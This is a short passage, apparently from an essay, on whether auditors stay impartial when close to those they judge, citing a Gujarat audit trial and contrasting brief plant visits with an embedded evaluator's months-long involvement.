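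Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which would make capture very hard to prevent. The Gujarat trial is more hopeful, because firms that filed false reports for their own clients were much more honest when someone else assigned and paid them. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and an embedded evaluator may spend months among the people whose work it is judging.
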